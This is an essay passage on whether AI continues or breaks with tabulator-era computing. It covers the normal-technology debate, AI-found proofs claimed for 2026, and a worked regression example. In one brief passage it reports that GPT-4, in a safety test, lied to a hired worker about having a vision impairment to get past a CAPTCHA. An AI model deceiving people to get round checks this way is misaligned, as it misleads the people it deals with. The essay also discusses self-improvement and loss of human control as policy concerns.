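The linguist Emily Bender doubts that "AI" refers to a single thing that could continue or break with the past. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, Bender (2026) traces the name to a funding proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project. They needed a term that would group varied problems and distinguish them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces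 in photographs, transcribe speech and produce text. Bender regards these as separate systems, each built for its purpose, even where they share components. The common name helps salespeople, because someone who has seen a chatbot write a fluent letter may be more willing to believe that another program can identify criminals from their faces.

Bender thinks the fluency is misleading. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. If a user typed that the program hated her, it could ask why she thought so. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender thinks people react this way because they automatically make sense of language by working out what a writer must have meant, even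 when there is no writer.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already made the wider charge that "AI is always people" in *The AI Con* (2025). As examples of the hidden work, Bender's article cites people in India who handled payments for Amazon's checkout-free shops and people in Mexico who stepped in remotely when driverless taxis in the United States needed help. She also cites one research firm's 2020 estimate that data work accounts for about 80 per cent of the effort of making a machine-learning product. The census office of 1890 had a similar balance between punching cards and tabulating them.

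The description of separate, purpose-built systems fits protein prediction and face matching, but not language models. A single model can draft a letter, translate it, write a computer program and comment on a doctor's treatment plan. The ELIZA effect also explains less when someone can check the result, because whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on the user imagining a mind behind it.

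If, as Bender argues, "AI" does not refer to one technology, then the claim that AI continues the tabulator is as vague as the claim that AI breaks with it. For example, a program that scores loan applicants might be a late form of punched-card work, while a language model might be something new.

Bender's practical advice holds up better. She wants people to say which technology they mean, test it severely before use, and keep responsibility with named humans. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that choosing a contractor almost certainly requires judgement, and that officials who hand over the choice are avoiding the duty voters elected them to perform. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a related complaint about President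 Trump, who had just told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and derails policy.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential argument for treating AI as an ordinary technology. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will soon escape human control, and they expect its largest economic effects to take decades.

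Those who see AI as ordinary automation point to the number of steps between a laboratory and a changed economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, illustrates four of the steps with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies build a product on it, such as a code editor with AI inside. Individuals adopt the product, perhaps to write simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and habits adapt until, for example, people expect software made to fit one user. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so faster research need not speed up the rest.

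People who see AI as ordinary automation cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The engine had driven all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Large gains came when owners redesigned the building around the flow of work and changed how they hired, trained and organised their staff. This took about forty years. Punched cards took about as long to spread from the 1890 census to ordinary American corporate offices.

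Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Other delays have nothing to do with safety. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in September 2025, gives the example of American air traffic control, which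 still uses equipment from the mid-twentieth century despite its obvious drawbacks.

### Who has adopted AI?

The evidence on the speed of adoption is hard to interpret. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years, but they cost far more to try. Most people also used AI rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The guide makes a similar point about ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months but then apparently needed another year to reach 200 million.

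One of the guide's examples partly undermines its case. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began switching users to such models automatically, and use rose dramatically. A single product change removed the barrier without anyone needing retraining.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts very rapid progress, wrote the most detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor needs only a phone to get a second opinion from ChatGPT, and many doctors had started without asking their hospitals. The reply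 cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

The survey figures are inconclusive. According to the guide, a survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is probably too large to be sampling error, so the questions must have covered different things.

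The AI Futures Project's explanation is more convincing. A language model accepts ordinary requests, so one person can start using it for one task, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. Tabulators never spread this way because a clerk could not privately rent one and wire its plugboard for a one-off task. Individual adoption removes some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but mainly from the earlier steps. A law firm whose staff all use chatbots may still bill by the hour and wait months for a court date.

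Views still differed in late 2026. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called it "a rounding error in everyday life", but also described a revolution that compounds and could take a century. Both claims are impressions rather than counts, and Lambert's is compatible with either thesis.

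### How normal is "normal"?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a technology can spread slowly and still differ in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of electricity supports the objection, because electricity was hardly an extension of the steam engine. Their argument is about how societies adopt machines. It leaves open whether AI does the same thing as earlier machines, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think AI is a break from earlier computerisation.

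Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is strange to call a technology normal if it will automate larger and larger parts of human occupations. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The education writer Audrey Watters devoted a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), to rejecting the label. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but say it would not have signalled their opposition to the idea of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

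They also admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. The thesis is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which leaves time to shape them. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, which makes the general framework difficult to test. But the original essay made two testable predictions: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

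### If AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project considers recursive self-improvement the central disagreement. It expects that within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, AI systems will improve their successors so effectively that the usual obstacles stop mattering. On this account, slow adoption by hospitals and farms would not matter, because the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have little regulation to slow them and every incentive to use their own products. A superintelligent system could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

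Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the machine, so a better design cannot remove them. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in months. It attributes the two decades spent on driverless cars to how inefficiently those systems learned from data, and says future systems may learn faster. This is a fair criticism of the driving example, although teenagers start with years of experience of roads and other people. The objection is weaker for medicine, because a system that needs fewer patients in a trial must still wait to see whether they recover.

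Self-improvement has since taken a larger place in the normal technology argument. In 2025 the guide stated that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and acknowledged only in a footnote that this would make the framework more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 the condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But with that condition, the framework can no longer count as evidence that no break will come.

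### Computerisation as a movement

Adoption also depends on what people believe a machine will do. In 1988 the American social scientists Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono proposed that organisations often computerise because a "computerization movement" urges them to, much as a political movement urges reform. The movement includes consultants, journalists, professional bodies and enthusiasts as well as manufacturers. Its members believe more computing will make the world better, and tend to see reluctant users as the main obstacle. Kling and Iacono's examples included office automation, personal computing, computer-based education and artificial intelligence.

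*Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu* (Han, Gstrein and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to the recent enthusiasm for AI. It compares that enthusiasm with selected earlier movements and with Big Data, the drive to collect and analyse very large data sets, which provided infrastructure for AI. It finds that the movements began, gathered momentum, spread and affected society in similar ways. Shared beliefs influenced adoption as much as the technology did, and similar ideals kept mobilising people while the machines changed. W. B. Worthington's 1953 warning that firms should not wait for the computer would fit this pattern well.

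The pattern is limited evidence for continuity. Han and colleagues selected the cases, and historians are less likely to study movements that failed early. More importantly, movements form around technologies that disappoint as well as ones that succeed, so recognising a movement does not show whether its technology will work. Kling and Iacono's 1988 list included both the personal computer, which soon reached most offices, and an AI industry that was about to lose much of its funding.

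### Resilience or restriction

The dispute over speed leads to different advice about dangerous uses of AI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, for resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. They oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary the more it rests on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Limits on who may have powerful AI at all score high on this scale, while voluntary tests before release score low and could give defenders time to prepare.

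Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such limits would last. Governments have been able to restrain the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match the leading systems within months. In the original essay they also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with harms like those earlier technologies caused, such as inequality.

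The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that growth and employment so far look like the effects of a normal technology, but he disagrees with their policy. AI systems acquire abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and he thinks this could justify stopping companies from releasing them. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt. Slow adoption, such as the forty years it took to rearrange factories, therefore offers no protection against misuse, and the case for resilience depends on whether new abilities help defenders more than attackers.

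The AI Futures Project goes further than Thompson. It denies that people can safely control advanced AI without also making its goals match their own, and thinks governments should prepare for dangers that are neither proven nor immediate. The disagreement matters less for laws about present harms. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to rules on deepfakes, misinformation or the displacement of workers.

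Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience depends on governments doing ordinary policymaking well, and they describe the American federal government as sclerotic. If institutions adapt as slowly as their theory predicts, the defences may also arrive late.

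## The case for a break

Supporters of the break thesis can accept almost everything in the case for continuity, including that IBM sold computers to its tabulator customers, who used them for payroll. They argue that what the machine can do has changed, but they disagree about when.

Some put the break in the 1940s, when engineers built the first machines that could do any computable task. If this universality is decisive, a language model is just one more program, and AI continues the computer, which broke with the tabulator. A competing view puts the break in the last fifteen years, when computers began to learn to do things that nobody had known how to program. On this view, a payroll computer of 1955 belongs with the tabulators it replaced, and the computer of the 1940s was only a precondition for the break. The futurist Ray Kurzweil fits neither group, since he expects a steady trend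 to end in a break.

### One machine for every job

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. For each symbol it might read and each internal state it might be in, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Machines for adding and sorting have different tables. So far this resembles a tabulator, with the plugboard in place of the table.

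Turing then noticed that a table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on the tape. He showed how to build one machine, the universal machine, that reads the table of any other machine and does whatever that machine would have done. A tabulator that worked this way could read a description of a plugboard from its cards and behave as though someone had wired it that way. Before such machines existed, an office could teach a completely new job only to a person.

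The rules also make the next step depend on what the machine has just read, which programmers call conditional branching. In a tabulator room, this was the operator's job. To find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, for example, a program can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The pair becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Another pair might take four hundred subtractions instead of four, and the programmer doesn't need to know the number in advance.

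Many histories begin with ENIAC, the American machine of 1945, which was electronic and could branch but was not yet a stored-program computer. The first stored program ran in Manchester in June 1948. The idea of a general-purpose machine was much older. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a steam-powered successor to his Difference Engine that would have used punched cards like those that controlled patterns on a Jacquard loom. Babbage never built it, but Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* estimates that it would have needed about three seconds for an addition. Punched cards were therefore part of the design of a programmable machine half a century before the 1890 census, and the office-machine industry then spent decades improving tabulators without arriving at one. This favours a break, because experience with tabulators was evidently not enough to produce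 a programmable machine.

Universality is easier to defend as a practical difference between computers and tabulators than as a theoretical one. The operators of the Finnish bank's computer could switch from savings accounts to artillery shells by loading another program, which no tabulator room could do. In theory, universality doesn't require a sophisticated machine. Mathematicians have proved that some very simple systems are universal, including the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Shirriff's suspicion that accounting machines could have computed anything, given a supply of freshly punched cards, is quite plausible. And no real computer has the endless tape that Turing assumed, so none is universal in the strict sense.

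But universality guarantees only that a program exists for every computable job, and someone still has to find it. In principle, a computer of 1950 could have found a proof of any provable theorem by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one. This is impractical for all but very short proofs, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives more 50-character strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the break came in the 1940s, it was in what machines could do once people had worked out the program.

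### Programs that nobody wrote

Ada Lovelace, Babbage's collaborator, wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. As Antikythera recounts, Turing answered her in a BBC radio talk in 1951. He agreed with her about programs written in the usual way. But a universal machine can imitate any computable process, and Turing thought the workings of the brain might be such a process. If so, a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain.

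Those who put the break in recent AI think something close to this has now happened. Their first argument is that developers no longer specify the behaviour they want. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a face, because people do it without knowing how. Training produces a model that can do it anyway, and developers discover much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Antikythera overstates the contrast when it describes traditional code as something whose function the programmer fully understands in advance, since any large program does things that nobody intended. But programmers can usually trace a bug to a line that somebody wrote, which they can't do with a strange answer from a neural network.

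Recent systems are also general in a way that the universal machine was not. A universal machine can run any program, but someone has to write a new one for each new job, while a language model needs only a description of the job in ordinary words.

How far this generality extends is uncertain. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Unlike in most fields, a machine can often check the answers in mathematics and programming, which gives training a clear signal, but no program can check a wedding plan. The claim that one system can attempt most intellectual tasks is therefore stronger than the claim that it can do them all well.

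### A tool or an agent?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known argument that AI acts for itself. In *Nexus* (2024), he follows information networks from clay tablets to the internet and argues that the earlier technologies only connected people. A tablet could record a tax debt but not decide whom to tax, and a printing press could copy a book but not write one or choose which to print. Computers can make decisions and produce new ideas, so Harari counts them as members of the network and calls AI an agent rather than a tool. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals and treats consciousness as a separate matter, so by calling AI an agent he does not mean that it has feelings.

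One of Harari's main examples is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during a campaign of ethnic cleansing. Facebook's managers had set the goal of keeping people engaged, and through trial and error the algorithms came to promote outrage because it was effective at this. Nobody at the company had programmed them to favour hatred, so Harari assigns part of the responsibility to the algorithms.

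The example is weaker than it looks, because the managers chose the measure of success and could have changed it or switched the system off. A thermostat also chooses when to turn on the heating, and the selectors in a tabulator chose where to send a number. If every such choice makes a machine an agent, then agents are not new. Machines do differ in how much is left to them between the goal a person sets and the action they take. A thermostat has two options, while Facebook's system had a huge number of posts to choose from but could only rank them.

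Harari's other well-known case is closer to what he means. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. It asked a worker on an online job site for help and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, replied that it had a vision impairment. No one had suggested that lie. But the model could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated one for it.

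By 2026 the human part had become much smaller. In August, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had teams of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Over eleven days, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Harari's description fits these agents better than the systems available when he wrote the book.

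Harari is not entirely clear about when the break occurred. He says the first computers already had the potential to decide and create, though they could hardly use it. This gives some support to both versions of the break thesis, but nearly all his evidence comes from recent systems.

### The proofs of 2026

The fourth argument is that AI now produces knowledge its makers lacked, and that in 2026 it answered questions the world's experts had not known how to answer. The tabulator also produced new knowledge, since nobody knew how many American blacksmiths had been born in England until the census office ran the cards. But the census clerks already knew how to find out and lacked only the time.

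The most famous of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. If he was right, the estimate is always close to the true count. At one million, for instance, the error has to be less than 550.

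On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why the proof's correctness was no longer in doubt a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

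Few people had expected it so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In September, OpenAI had solved another of the seven Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

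The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been disproved in October. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions all at once. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so every extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found better methods, but the work still multiplied by some fixed factor for each variable. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesised that this was unavoidable: for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ.

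OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains in Computational Complexity. The new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor after *n* shrinks towards zero, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm beats 2ᶜⁿ whatever the value of *c*. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving aside a constant, it is 1 when there are 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow expects that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The result's importance is theoretical, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

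Anthropic reached the same conclusion separately. It states in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which showed that people could take up the idea and improve it.

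These were the most striking results among hundreds. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. In 2022 Fortnow thought that AI able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was still far off. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself.

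### Computers had surprised people before

Supporters of continuity can point out that machines have long done things their makers did not foresee. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved with practice until it played better than he did. The Logic Theorist, a program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, found a neater proof of one theorem than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published. Simon and Allen Newell listed the program as a co-author when they submitted the proof to a journal, but the journal rejected it.

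This is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning or surprise is new in itself, since both are about as old as AI, but it is a poor answer to the results of 2026. Samuel had to choose which features of a position his draughts program should consider, and the Logic Theorist's proof was of a theorem that logicians had already proved. The 3-SAT algorithm, by contrast, overturned an assumption that specialists had relied on for a quarter of a century. One real similarity is that Lean gives a mathematical problem exact rules and a clear finish, like those of a game of draughts, so success there need not carry over to work that has neither.

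Computer-assisted proof has a long history too. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map in which neighbouring countries must differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could read, and they have the same complaint, more strongly, about the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert who read Alpöge's short outline told Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously.

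Mathematicians have relied on machines to check proofs for fifty years. Appel and Haken, however, supplied the strategy and used the computer for the routine work, a division of labour de Prony would have recognised. A better precedent dates from 1996, when a theorem-proving program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program found the proof itself after about eight days, so a machine had solved an open problem well before the 2020s. But it worked by searching through rearrangements of equations, and the Robbins conjecture happened to be solvable that way. The program could not have started on the Riemann hypothesis or done a task outside mathematics, such as answering a letter.

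Some of the new proofs are readable. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Human experts had already worked through that proof when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared.

### Who chose the problem?

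The last continuity reply is that people still choose the goals and build the systems, and it applies well to the Riemann proof. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, and he guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Kakaes thinks this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of its human guide.

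The reply is weaker for those other results. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. For the 3-SAT algorithm, people supplied the machine, its training and presumably the question, but none of the steps to the answer. A city that commissions a concert hall also chooses the goal, but nobody concludes that the architect is just the city's tool. Sometimes the result isn't the one people requested. In August 2026, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a different new result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

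The models also learned from human mathematics and still use it. The mathematician Tim Gowers discussed an earlier result, OpenAI's disproof in May of a conjecture about distances between points. He noted that the model had drawn on difficult work by people, but he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Every mathematician builds on earlier work, so relying on it does not distinguish the models from human mathematicians.

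Among mathematicians, the dispute over tools and agents is now an argument about authorship. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Since May, OpenAI has put only the company's name on its results, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had always combined several things, including having the idea, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake. An AI system can now have the idea and perhaps answer questions about it. The continuity reply is strongest on responsibility, because someone still has to answer for the work.

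OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts of proofs as raw research data and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. That work gives people more than a clerical role. The largest question in computer science, P versus NP, is also still open. It is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He has also given up predicting what AI will prove next.

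The replies reduce the break but don't remove it. Machine learning, machine-checked proofs and even machine-found proofs all existed before 2000, but no single kind of system could then take on major problems across several fields and sometimes solve them without guidance. Those who put the break in the 1940s can fairly add that the systems that now do this all run on stored-program computers.

### Slowing down and keeping control

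Some people saw the mathematics as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis a "coal mine canary" for dangerous systems and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. If AI is a break of that kind, governments could make a fatal mistake by waiting to see what goes wrong before writing rules, as they did with earlier machines.

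On 30 November 2026, the heads of a company and a government both acted as though a break was at least possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend). Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

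Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In *Nexus*, Harari made the narrower proposal that governments outlaw counterfeit people as they do counterfeit money, so that no program can pose as a human in public debate.

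Not all of this requires a break, since filters against misuse make sense for any powerful tool. Bender also wants humans to stay responsible for decisions, but she worries that officials will hand over their duties, while Burnham fears that machines will escape human direction altogether. They could agree on a principle of human control and still disagree about what would violate it.

The delay in training depends much more on the break thesis, because it makes most sense if the next model could do irreversible harm. It also costs Anthropic money, which makes it harder to dismiss as the sales talk of revolution that Haigh found in the 1950s. It is not very extraordinary on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, because Anthropic restricted only itself. The stronger criticism is that six weeks is very little if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes. The AI Futures Project, which expects a break,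 estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

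## Do a tabulator and a neural network perform the same operation?

By the late 1920s, American researchers were using tabulators to fit statistical models to data. Training a neural network also fits a statistical model to data, so a technical link may support the continuity thesis, regardless of who sold and bought the machines. Solving one small problem with both methods is the easiest way to see how much they have in common.

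### Statistics on the night shift

Regression finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others, for example the price of farmland from the crops it yields. The best formula is usually defined as the one with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, a standard called least squares. Astronomers had used this method since the early nineteenth century to calculate the orbits of comets, but a large survey needed more arithmetic than one person could do.

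*The Origins of Statistical Computing* (Grier, 2006) describes the laboratories that American universities and government offices set up around tabulators. Many consisted of one professor who had arranged to use the business office's machines during the second or third shift.

Henry A. Wallace, who published his family's farm newspaper in Iowa and later became U.S. Vice President, learned regression from a textbook. In 1923 he gained access to a tabulator at an insurance company in Des Moines and taught himself to calculate correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The next year he taught the subject to staff at Iowa State College on ten Saturdays. According to Kempthorne (1993), Wallace and a colleague hauled the insurance company's equipment to the college and back.

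George Snedecor, who taught statistics at the college, helped him turn the material into a pamphlet, *Correlation and Machine Calculation* (1925). Grier points out that the title misleads modern readers, because the machines it describes were mostly desk calculators. A tabulator could produce the sums that a regression needs, but it was nearly useless for solving the resulting equations.

Snedecor obtained tabulators for the college in 1927. Columbia University opened its Statistical Bureau in 1929, after Benjamin Wood, who wanted to analyse educational tests, wrote to the head of IBM. Wood received three truckloads of equipment, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The Columbia University Statistical Bureau 1928-1933*. The astronomer Wallace Eckert remembered watching the machines add at 150 cards a minute, but they could not multiply, and regression requires multiplication.

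### Multiplying with a machine that only adds

In 1928 A. E. Brandt of Iowa State published a way round this, and in 1929 the Columbia bureau described one named after Mendenhall, Warren and Hollerith. Statisticians called the technique progressive digiting.

Suppose an office has three cards, each with two numbers, *x* and *y*: (3, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 5). It needs the sum of the products *xy*, which is 12 + 12 + 5 = 29. A clerk sorts the cards from highest *x* to lowest and runs them through the tabulator, which prints the running total of *y* after each card.

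| *x* | *y* | Running total of *y* | Running total of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| | Sum of the running totals | 29 | 14 |

The running totals of *y* add up to 29, the sum of the products. The first card's 4 is in all three totals, the 6 is in two of them, and the 5 is only in the last, so the machine has added each *y* exactly *x* times. A second counter can add *x* during the same run, and its running totals add up to 14, the sum of the squares (9 + 4 + 1).

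Every value of *x* below the highest must appear in the deck. Without the middle card, the running totals would be 4 and 9, which add up to 13 instead of the correct 17 (12 + 5). The tabulator has to take the total of 4 twice, once for the 3 and once for the missing 2. *Computing Manual* (Gruenberger, 1952), a University of Wisconsin guide, gave a solution: add a dummy card for each digit, which made the machine take a total but added nothing to it. Larger numbers needed a run for each digit. For two-digit values such as 23, the clerk sorted the deck on the units digit and ran it, then sorted on the tens digit and ran it again. Shifting the second result one column to the left multiplied it by ten.

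The method was practical but sometimes slow. The Wisconsin office recommended two copies of every deck, so that one could be sorted while the other was tabulated. Gruenberger's worst case, correlating 20 variables for 20 decks of about 200 cards with some of the data missing, could occupy three machines and an operator for six months.

### One line, fitted twice

The office can now fit a line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, to the three cards. Calculus shows that the least-squares line must satisfy two equations, which statisticians call the normal equations:

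Σ*y* = *na* + *b*Σ*x*

Σ*xy* = *a*Σ*x* + *b*Σ*x*²

Here Σ means "the sum over all the cards" and *n* is the number of cards. With the tabulator's totals, the equations become 15 = 3*a* + 6*b* and 29 = 6*a* + 14*b*. Doubling the first gives 30 = 6*a* + 12*b*, and subtracting that from the second leaves −1 = 2*b*. So *b* is −0.5, *a* is 6, and the line is *y* = 6 − 0.5*x*. It predicts 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the three cards, whose true values are 4, 6 and 5.

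In the 1920s, a person did this last part with a desk calculator. Brandt, who ran the Iowa State laboratory after Snedecor, recruited clerks to do it. One of them, Mary Clem, stayed for fifty years.

A machine-learning program can find the same line by gradient descent, the small repeated corrections that train a network's weights, starting here from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. The quantity to reduce is half the sum of the squared errors, where the half only gets rid of a factor of 2. The gradients, which are the rates at which this quantity changes as *a* and *b* change, are:

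for *a*: Σ(*a* + *bx* − *y*) = 3*a* + 6*b* − 15

for *b*: Σ*x*(*a* + *bx* − *y*) = 6*a* + 14*b* − 29

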